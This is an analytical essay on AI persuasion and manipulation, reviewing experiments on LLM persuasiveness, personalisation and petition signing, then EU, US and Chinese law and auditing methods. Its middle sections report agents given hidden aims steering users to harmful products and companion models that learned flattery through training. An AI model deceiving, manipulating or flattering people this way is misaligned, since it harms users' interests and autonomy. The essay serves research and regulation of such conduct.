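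This is roughly what Barnes's argument would predict if people's defences evolved to cope with human speakers, not with a machine that makes 37 checkable claims in 15 minutes. But we would also see this if people had no special defences and just gave weight to evidence.

It is not obvious that persuading people with such a volume of claims counts as ordinary argument. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05). Perhaps each claim adds a little weight, or a longer list is more likely to include the one point that matters to a given listener. But people may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. If people do prefer long lists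 for that last reason, an agent that padded its case with weak or false claims would be exploiting a preference that has no bearing on the merits, as premise 1 requires. That preference would probably be much more useful to a manipulator than a resembling face.

### What personal data adds

A self-morph is one form of tailoring. Another is the use of personal data, which Francesco Salvi tested in debates before he led the experiment with sponsored Kindle books. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some of these opponents received sociodemographic data about the participant.

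The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher (95% interval 26% to 161%) when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data than when it was a human. The paper also expresses this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, ignoring ties. The two figures are equivalent, since odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%.

The comparison changes two things at once, because the opponent is a machine and also has the data. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported that GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by only 21.3%, which was not statistically significant. These results show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive only if the gap between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it is itself significant.

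The 2025 article said that this gap was significant too (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the interval for the change in odds runs from −3% to 128%, so personal data might have had no effect or more than doubled the odds.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of personalisation far more precisely, testing three ways of using personal information. The simplest was to tell the model the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it. The other two trained models on such information together with nine facts about each participant, such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The effect seems to be real, but it is about a fifth of the gain from instructing the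 models to use facts.

Smaller studies disagree about whether tailoring makes written messages more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to individuals were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reported that ChatGPT could write effective messages for particular personality traits, in marketing and health as well as politics. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that it is more useful to ask which kinds of personalisation help, and by how much, than whether personalisation can help at all, because someone who can tailor a message can still use any option open to someone who can't.

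The 0.43-point effect shows that tailoring can work and still add very little compared with the argument itself. It is not an estimate of what morphing an agent's face to resemble the user would add. Advance data about the user may add little in a conversation because the agent can learn what it needs by asking, but it cannot acquire a likeness to the user that way.

### From opinions to actions

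Most of these results are ratings of political statements, which people can change without having to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to a decision. In experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as animal welfare and nuclear disarmament. The researchers counted only people who went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second, than among people who had talked to an AI about something neutral.

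The conditions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. This is weak evidence that they are unrelated, because with so few combinations the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55.

In the second experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue was the most effective of eight instructions at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures (16.2 points). An instruction that combined all the strategies did best at getting signatures (23.7 points). It let the model use facts, emotional appeals, anticipated regret and small commitments leading to larger ones.

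So psychological tactics may add several points to the effect that information has on people's actions. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an AI can gain influence from something other than the facts it presents. But not all of the tactics are exploitative. One of them, implementation intentions, means helping people plan when and how they will act. The effect on signatures was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mostly getting them to act on their own opinion. That is still influence, but it would be hard to say it worked against them.

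In the fourth experiment with expert persuaders, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p compared with a neutral conversation. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by about 21p. Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed it to explain concretely what a donation achieves. The canvassers had to type, so they lost any advantage they normally get from their voice and presence, and the comparison applies only to fundraising by text.

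No experiment described here measured a decision with large stakes. People part more easily with a pound they received minutes earlier than with savings. Participants who chose sponsored books also had little to lose. In a pilot, Salvi and colleagues found that almost everyone gave up their chosen book for two dollars, so few participants can have cared much which book they got. The tactics that sold sponsored books might work far less well for a mortgage or a car.

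### Telling a model to manipulate

The models in those studies mostly argued openly for a position. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave agents a hidden aim that ran against the user's interest. Their 233 participants played a person who had to either choose a product, such as a fitness tracker, or handle a personal difficulty, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that probably did not exist and one with a low price but a costly subscription.

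Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. One agent tried to help. A second had a secret target among the harmful options and earned points for steering the participant to it. A third had the same target and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Agent | Switched to a harmful product | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
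|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two product figures. The gap between neutral and hidden-aim agents is large either way.)

The list of tactics had no measurable effect. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each product figure is based on about 117 decisions, and the rough 95% interval for the effect of the list runs from −14 to 11 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The agent without the list could also invent its own tactics, and it had the user's personality scores and instructions to reason about the user's weaknesses. The experiment therefore doesn't compare manipulation with plain argument. It suggests that a current model can mislead someone without being given a list of tactics, which is more worrying than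 if the list had been essential.

The list did have a drawback for the manipulator, because it made more shoppers suspicious. Without a prompt from the researchers, 29% of the shoppers whose agent had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those whose agent had only the aim. Still, most people in both groups called their agent helpful.

These percentages probably overstate the effect in a real shop, because the money was imaginary, the needs belonged to a fictional person, and participants could not look up the product elsewhere. More than a quarter of shopping decisions got worse even with the neutral agent, which suggests the good option was not always obvious.

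Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, by Akbulut and colleagues, was much larger and measured separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds. Participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group read cards that argued for one side. The others talked to the model, which always had a covert goal. Some of them talked to a version instructed to use manipulative cues, including false promises and appeals to fear and guilt, and the rest talked to one instructed not to deceive.

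In the policy conversations, another language model checked each reply for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had been told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had not. Despite using the cues more often, the version told to use them was not significantly more effective on any policy measure, although both versions were more effective than the cards on most measures. The version told to use the cues did strengthen more people's existing views about an investment and reverse more people's preferences between supplements.

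People who encountered appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to move towards the model's position, while attacks on an opposing group were associated with more change. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt only when someone was already resisting. An experiment would have to assign the cues at random to show which ones work.

The results also varied by subject and country. The model had the most success with investments and the least with supplements, where the version told not to deceive strengthened people's views less often than the cards did. Participants in India responded differently from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure. A developer who tested a model only on British voters would therefore learn little about its effect on Indian investors.

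Many cheaper evaluations measure only whether a model attempts manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues describe DarkBench, which checks a model's replies for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking, and other tests in which a second model plays the user. Such tests can show that a developer has a problem to fix, but they can't show that a real user would have changed her mind. They may also misjudge the attempts themselves, because Gemini used more manipulative cues in artificial conversations generated by the DeepMind team than it did with people.

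### How long the effects last

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study retained 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted participants in the study with expert persuaders, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero.

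About 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months, whereas practically nothing would have remained if people had kept losing opinion change at the first month's rate. Most of the change seems to disappear early and the rest more slowly, although the two studies used different models and issues. The lasting effect also makes it unlikely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

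When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable lasting effect on how much they gave.

How long a change in belief needs to last depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign needs an opinion to last until polling day, while a shop needs it to last only until the customer pays, and a subscription service profits if the customer then forgets to cancel. An assistant that people use every day could also renew the effect before it faded. Barnes thought this was the most important opportunity, but it is also the least studied. The experiments on flattering assistants and companion apps' farewell messages lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks. Nobody appears to have tested whether the effects of hundreds of persuasive conversations with the same agent add up or wear off, or whether the conversations start to annoy people.

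### A small shift across 10,000 decisions

To see how much a small advantage matters, suppose 10,000 customers each talk to a shop's agent once and then decide whether to buy. After the conversation, each customer has a willingness to buy, scored from 0 to 100, and buys if the score is above 50. Assume the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and half the customers buy after hearing the agent's arguments. The shop then adds tailoring that raises every score by 0.43 points, the average that personal data added in the political experiments.

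The shift is 0.43 / 25 = 0.017 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that raises the share above the threshold from 50% to 50.69%, so tailoring adds 69 sales to the shop's 5,000. If only one customer in ten would have bought without tailoring, the same shift adds about 30.

If the arguments raised everyone's score by 10.6 points, as the fact-based instruction did for political opinions, only about 3,360 of the 10,000 people would have bought without them. The arguments would then account for about 1,640 sales, more than 20 times as many as the tailoring.

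The chance that tailoring changed any one customer's decision is about 1 in 145. If an unwanted purchase leaves her £20 worse off, her expected loss is about 14p, and she would be right not to worry about it. But a company with five million such conversations a month would make 34,500 extra sales. At £10 profit on each, it would earn an extra £345,000 a month, while its customers would lose £690,000 in total.

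The company could also confirm that the tailoring worked. It would need about 82,000 customers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 50.69%. That is roughly a day's business for the company, but few academic researchers could afford to recruit so many people.

The weakest assumption is that a shift in opinion turns into purchases in this way, since opinions and actions did not change together in the petition experiments. Shoppers may also respond differently from people discussing politics, and the standard deviation of 25 is only a plausible figure. The calculation counts net changes, so the total would be the same if tailoring put some customers off but attracted slightly more. It also assumes that people will talk to the agent. Participants in the experiments were paid to do so. A campaign might struggle to get a voter to chat for 15 minutes, but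 a shop has less difficulty because its customers come with questions.

### No trial of a resembling face

None of these experiments shows what the 0.43 figure would be with a self-morph, and there still appears to be no published trial of a self-morph on an agent built on a modern language model. Lim and colleagues came closest when they tested a gender-matched coach.

Research on other embodied agents gives little reason to expect a large effect. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn note that reviews have found no consistent advantage in giving an agent a body. They cite an experiment with Future You, a system that lets people talk to a simulated older version of themselves. Its text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects. But users know whom the agent represents, so the experiment does not test the effect of a likeness they haven't noticed.

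The effect of a face may also depend on how much the agent says, since the face could matter little in a conversation where the agent makes 37 claims. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to a self-morph or a control morph, and to an agent that argues at length or one that says very little.

A trial should measure a real choice, such as whether participants buy a product. If about half would buy it anyway, detecting a difference of one percentage point between a face morphed to resemble the participant and a control face would require about 39,000 people per group. Even with only those two groups, the trial would need about 78,000 people, slightly more than the largest persuasion experiment so far.

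## What the law prohibits, and how a hidden technique could be found

A regulator who suspected a company of blending customers' faces into its agent would have to act without a trial of that size. This would matter more under laws that require evidence that a technique harmed people than under laws that require only evidence that the company used someone's face without permission.

### The European ban on manipulation

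The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 5 bans some practices outright, and the first of these bans took effect in February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final text added manipulative and deceptive ones after amendments from the European Parliament.

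The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
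4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission calls a technique subliminal if people remain unaware of the influence, how it works or its effect on their decisions. This is broader than psychologists' strict definition. A purposefully manipulative technique is designed, or objectively aimed, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist.

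To be prohibited, a technique must substantially distort people's behaviour, but the company need not have intended this. The Commission takes guidance from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under that law, an authority has to show only that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. Because a tailored technique may work on only one person, the Commission also lets authorities consider the effect on specific individuals.

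To make an informed decision, a person needs to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. A customer who doesn't know about a self-morph lacks that last piece of knowledge. But the prohibition applies only if her ability to make an informed decision is appreciably impaired, which excludes minor effects.

**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are. However, the Commission adds that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case, so many trivial losses apparently do not add up to significant harm.

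Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. Like point (a), it requires that the system materially distort behaviour and that the harm be significant, but it does not require that the person be less able to make an informed decision. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under point (b), because anyone can be lonely, but a company that exploits it could still break point (a).

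The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

### A sales agent with the customer's face

Suppose the online shop from the first section blends a customer's photograph into its agent's face without telling her. The first condition holds because the shop is using an AI system. The second probably holds too, because the European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images hidden in other visual content that people don't consciously perceive. A self-morph reasonably fits that description, since the customer sees the face but doesn't notice her own features in it.

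But the Commission also says that a subliminal technique must be capable of influencing behaviour, so the shop could object that self-morphs have not been shown to work. An internal memo proposing the blend to raise sales would help the authority show that the shop aimed to distort behaviour. The authority would still need to connect the blend to customers' decisions. The Commission says the effect need not have happened yet, but there must be sufficient indication, based partly on existing scientific knowledge, that it is likely. The shop's lawyers would cite Peer and colleagues, who found no effect on hiring or disclosure.

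In a case against an ordinary shop, harm is the hardest element to prove. Even if the blend did change decisions, someone who bought a £20 lamp she didn't want has not suffered significant harm, particularly if she can return it. An agent selling high-interest loans or risky investments could cause losses large enough to count.

### A companion that learned to flatter

The second case is a companion app whose model flatters users because its training rewarded their approval. Despite the word "purposefully" in point (a), the European Commission says that the ban also applies when no human intended the manipulation. It gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental, provided the company took appropriate steps to prevent reasonably likely harm.

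Now that the research on sycophancy is public, a company could not easily claim that flattery was unforeseeable. The authority could also cite that research as evidence that flattery affects people, although the effects were much smaller when the comparison was with a neutral model.

Whether the ban applies again depends on harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a companion app makes users emotionally dependent and potentially causes suicidal behaviour, which counts as significant harm. In another, a companion has human features that make users more engaged, but it is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment, so the ban does not apply. The two apps could look identical at launch, so an authority would need to follow users for months to tell them apart. The experiments on flattery and companions have lasted a few weeks at most.

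If the user is 14, the case is easier to make under point (b). The authority would not have to show that the companion impaired an informed decision, and the Commission says that harm tolerable for adults may be unacceptable for children. It mentions systems that imitate human emotion and encourage unhealthy attachment in children.

### What weak evidence does to a claim of harm

Suppose a customer sues for damages because a shop's tailoring made her buy something. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, she would usually have to show that the tailoring more likely than not caused her loss. We can estimate her chances from the share of all purchases that would not have happened without it:

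share due to tailoring = (buyers with tailoring − buyers without) / buyers with tailoring

In the last section's example, tailoring raised the number of buyers from 5,000 to 5,069 out of 10,000. If it put nobody off buying, it caused 69 of the 5,069 purchases, or about 1.4%. Nobody could tell which 69 customers were affected, so each buyer's claim would fail even though the shop had certainly gained.

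A larger effect might not be enough. The highest effect compatible with Peer and colleagues' laboratory study was about d = 0.29 on ratings of trust. If all of that carried over to willingness to buy, a shop that sold to 50% of its customers would sell to about 61%, and the blend would account for 19% of purchases. For a shop that started at 10%, the blend would account for about 38% of purchases, which is still below half.

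By contrast, the persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with Kindle books accounted for about 63% of the sponsored choices on the same calculation, (61.2 − 22.4) / 61.2. This is the best evidence of an effect, but there was hardly any harm, because the participants lost little or nothing by choosing those books.

Instead of this test, Article 5 requires a plausible causal link, and it allows authorities to act before anyone is hurt. Still, the European Commission says that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. An authority would probably have trouble defending such a fine in court if it relied on an effect that researchers had failed to reproduce. The authority has to make the case, even though failure to detect an effect does not prove there is none.

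### Changes and enforcement up to December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, reports that the amendment added two prohibited practices and rolled back nothing already in force. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) says these cover AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

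They do not directly concern sales agents or companions, but they show another way to write a ban. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits a provider from marketing a system that is intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban is much easier to enforce than point (a) because an authority does not have to prove that the system changed anyone's decisions or that a particular victim suffered significant harm.

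Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the EU divides enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, the systems they build on their own models, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise other systems. A shop that put a blended face on someone else's model would normally answer to a national authority, while a company that ran a chatbot on a model it had trained would answer to the AI Office. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, about model safety, security, copyright and training data. No authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5.

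On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, and its wording does not require significant harm. In its impact assessment, the Commission had also favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out.

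The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also let adults turn off features that encourage excessive use, including "simulated relationships", according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that a shopping agent able to conclude contracts for a consumer would have to disclose any payment its provider received for proposing a purchase, and get the consumer's confirmation. Neither rule would require a shop to disclose whose features are in its agent's face. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the proposal, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

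### The face as personal data

Data law offers a simpler route against self-morphs, because it regulates the use of the photograph whether or not the blend works.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as data produced by specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. An ordinary photograph does not automatically count. Article 9 gives biometric data special protection only when a company processes it to identify someone uniquely. Software that marks the corners of a customer's eyes to blend her face with another measures her face without identifying her, so Article 9 probably doesn't apply. It would apply if the shop also used face recognition to identify returning customers.

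Her photograph is still personal data. The shop needs a legal basis for using it and must tell her the purpose. If the shop relies on consent, that consent must be specific and informed. Agreeing to "a more personal experience" or uploading a selfie to try on glasses would not cover blending her features into a sales agent's face. The shop could instead claim a legitimate interest in marketing, but it would have to weigh that against her interests and reasonable expectations, and few customers expect a sales agent to be made to look like them. The covert self-morph is therefore probably unlawful in the EU already. To get compensation, however, she would have to show some damage.

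In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of "face geometry". Before collecting one, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, for what specific purpose and for how long, and get a written release. The law excludes photographs, but a map of facial landmarks taken from a photograph is arguably a scan of face geometry. Whether the map must be able to identify the person is disputed. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* because the company's numerical "face signatures" could not identify people who did not use Facebook. A shop could argue that its landmarks can't identify customers either, though this would be harder to argue if it stored them with the customer's name.

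Illinois residents can sue without proving any injury beyond the violation. They can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. A negligent shop that scanned 10,000 residents without a release could owe $10 million, even if the blended faces had not increased sales. A release that named only a virtual fitting room as the purpose would probably not cover using the scan for a sales agent's face.

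Data law does little to stop AI from exploiting the other preferences. A synthetic face that strangers find trustworthy uses no customer's data, and neither does flattery that a model learned in training. An agent that imitates an acquaintance uses the acquaintance's data, so the acquaintance, rather than the customer, may have a claim.

### The United States and China

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC could argue that showing a customer an agent's face implies that the face wasn't blended with her own, and that she would have cared if she had known it was. The Stanford researchers found that people disliked learning of such blends, which would help the FTC's case but doesn't show that knowing would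 have changed a purchase.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The European Commission reads Article 5 differently. In the last section's example, customers lost 14p each on average but £690,000 a month in total. That total could support an American unfairness case, but the FTC would need evidence that the tailoring caused the loss.

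State laws on companion chatbots focus on disclosure and suicide prevention. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users regularly that they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and also makes operators remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. Neither law bans flattery, and both exclude bots used only for customer service.

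China's rules on human-like AI interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closer to covering companion apps. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited emotional manipulation and the use of "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. Providers could not design a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. They also had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily, which would rule out some of the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Chinese regulators often revise drafts, so this wording shows their aims but not necessarily every duty in the final rules. A design goal is easier to prove than a harmful effect if the regulator can obtain internal documents. But "emotional traps" is vague enough to give officials wide discretion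 over what companions may say.

The table applies the main laws to the two cases. The entries are judgements, since no court appears to have ruled on either.

| Law | What has to be shown | Covertly blended sales face | Flattering companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Technique, distorted decision and significant harm | Unlikely unless the purchase is a costly one | Possible if users become dependent or harm themselves |
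| EU unfair-practices law | Likely effect on a consumer's decision | Possible, but the evidence is weak | Possible where flattery sells something |
| GDPR | Personal data used without a legal basis or notice | Strong case | Weak, since flattery needs no personal data |
| Illinois biometric law | Face scan without a written release | Strong if the landmarks count as a scan | Only if the app scans faces |
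| US FTC Act | Material deception, or substantial injury | Possible, including for small losses to many people | Possible |
| California and New York companion laws | Missing notices or safety procedures | Excluded if the bot only serves customers | Covers notices and suicide risk, not flattery |

### What developers' own rules add

Major developers also restrict manipulation. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave, businesses building on Claude may not turn it against users' basic interests, for example by having it create false urgency.

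These rules would be hard to enforce against a blended face. If a shop adds the face separately from the language model, a developer who checks the model's logs for misuse will see an ordinary sales conversation. Rules about what customers may do with a model also do not remove a tendency to flatter that the developer trained into it.

Safety frameworks, in which developers say how they will handle dangerous capabilities, set a much higher threshold. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, covering models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks in April 2025, leaving it to usage policies and rules for model behaviour. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published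 in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. These documents address threats such as mass political manipulation, and a shop that earns slightly more from each thousand customers would fall far below their thresholds.

### How an auditor could look for covert tailoring

**Matched test users.** An auditor can open several accounts that are identical except for one feature and see whether the agent treats them differently. To look for self-morphs, she could recruit five volunteers of the same sex and similar age and appearance, have each upload a photograph, and record the face each of them sees. If all five see the same face, the agent did not tailor its face to them. If the faces differ, she can ask someone who doesn't know which account is which to match each face to a volunteer. The chance of getting all five right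 by guessing is

1 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 1/120, or about 0.8%.

Outside judges saw a likeness in Giang and colleagues' morphs, so this could work for fairly strong blends. Weaker blends might need more volunteers or face-comparison software.

The same method can test whether an agent pushes a product harder on customers who seem lonely. The auditor compares two matched profiles, so she doesn't need an unaltered assistant, but she still needs roughly a thousand conversations per profile to detect a five-point rise. If she tests 20 traits at the usual threshold of 0.05, she should expect about one false alarm. The test can miss tailoring if the company adapts its agent only after months of purchases, which a new account doesn't have, or if it recognises the test accounts and treats them normally. Comparing matched users also won't reveal an agent that steers everyone in the same way.

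**Comparing what real users see.** Volunteers can donate recordings of their conversations, which include the purchase histories that test accounts lack. An auditor could then compare the faces, prices and recommendations that different people received. However, volunteers are not a random sample, and they ask different questions, so the answers may differ for reasons other than hidden tailoring. Volunteers also have to share conversations that may be very personal.

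A company's **logs and internal records** could show which photograph was blended into the agent's face, what instructions the agent had and what behaviour its training rewarded. They could also contain the best evidence of the blend's effect, since the company may already have compared sales with and without it. But the company decides what to record and keep, and outsiders usually need legal powers to see the records.

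The EU's AI Office can demand information about the systems it supervises and, according to Mondaq, can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal demand. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may also help. Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in late August 2026. From January 2027 at the latest, OpenAI must therefore undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, so the strictest duties may not apply to the rest of the conversation.

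Comparing matched users and checking logs can show that tailoring took place, but measuring its effect requires a randomised trial, in which an auditor assigns people at random to the tailored agent or an untailored one. For a blended face, the untailored version is a control morph with the same script. Flattery has no obvious untailored version, since estimates of the harm from sycophancy differed depending on whether the comparison was a neutral model or a critical one. Such trials also have to be very large, and they cannot ethically expose people to the serious losses covered by Article 5. The European Commission says that the Act exempts research before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a shop could not defend using a harmful technique on its customers by calling it an experiment.

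### How broad a ban should be

The European Commission argues for a narrow reading because the fines are so high. Another reason for caution is that a ban on every influence unrelated to the merits of a choice would cover a cheerful voice, a stylised whale and a tutor who praises a struggling student. Companies would make their agents duller to avoid fines, and users would lose something they like without being any safer.

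However, a high threshold for harm excludes losses that are small for each person but large in total, and harms such as dependence that take months to appear. Some of these harms are hard to prove only because the company holds the evidence. If the law applies only after outside researchers have demonstrated an effect, companies have an incentive to keep their own experiments secret.

Legislators could avoid much of this dispute over the blended face by copying the new ban on intimate images. They could prohibit companies from putting a user's features into an agent's face without explicit consent, whatever the effect. Users would lose almost nothing, since a student who wants a tutor that looks like her could still have one. Legislators would have to follow a proper process, however. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that they rushed the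 new bans and should have used the Act's own review procedure. A specific ban is also easy to evade, since a shop could switch to a face that everyone finds trustworthy. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission extend its list of banned designs without a new law, although EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over how far that power can go.

Flattery is harder to ban because no clear line separates it from encouragement. A more practical rule would require companion companies to compare their models with a neutral version, follow users for months and give regulators the results. Regulators would then have the evidence that point (a) requires, though it would not settle how much flattery is too much.
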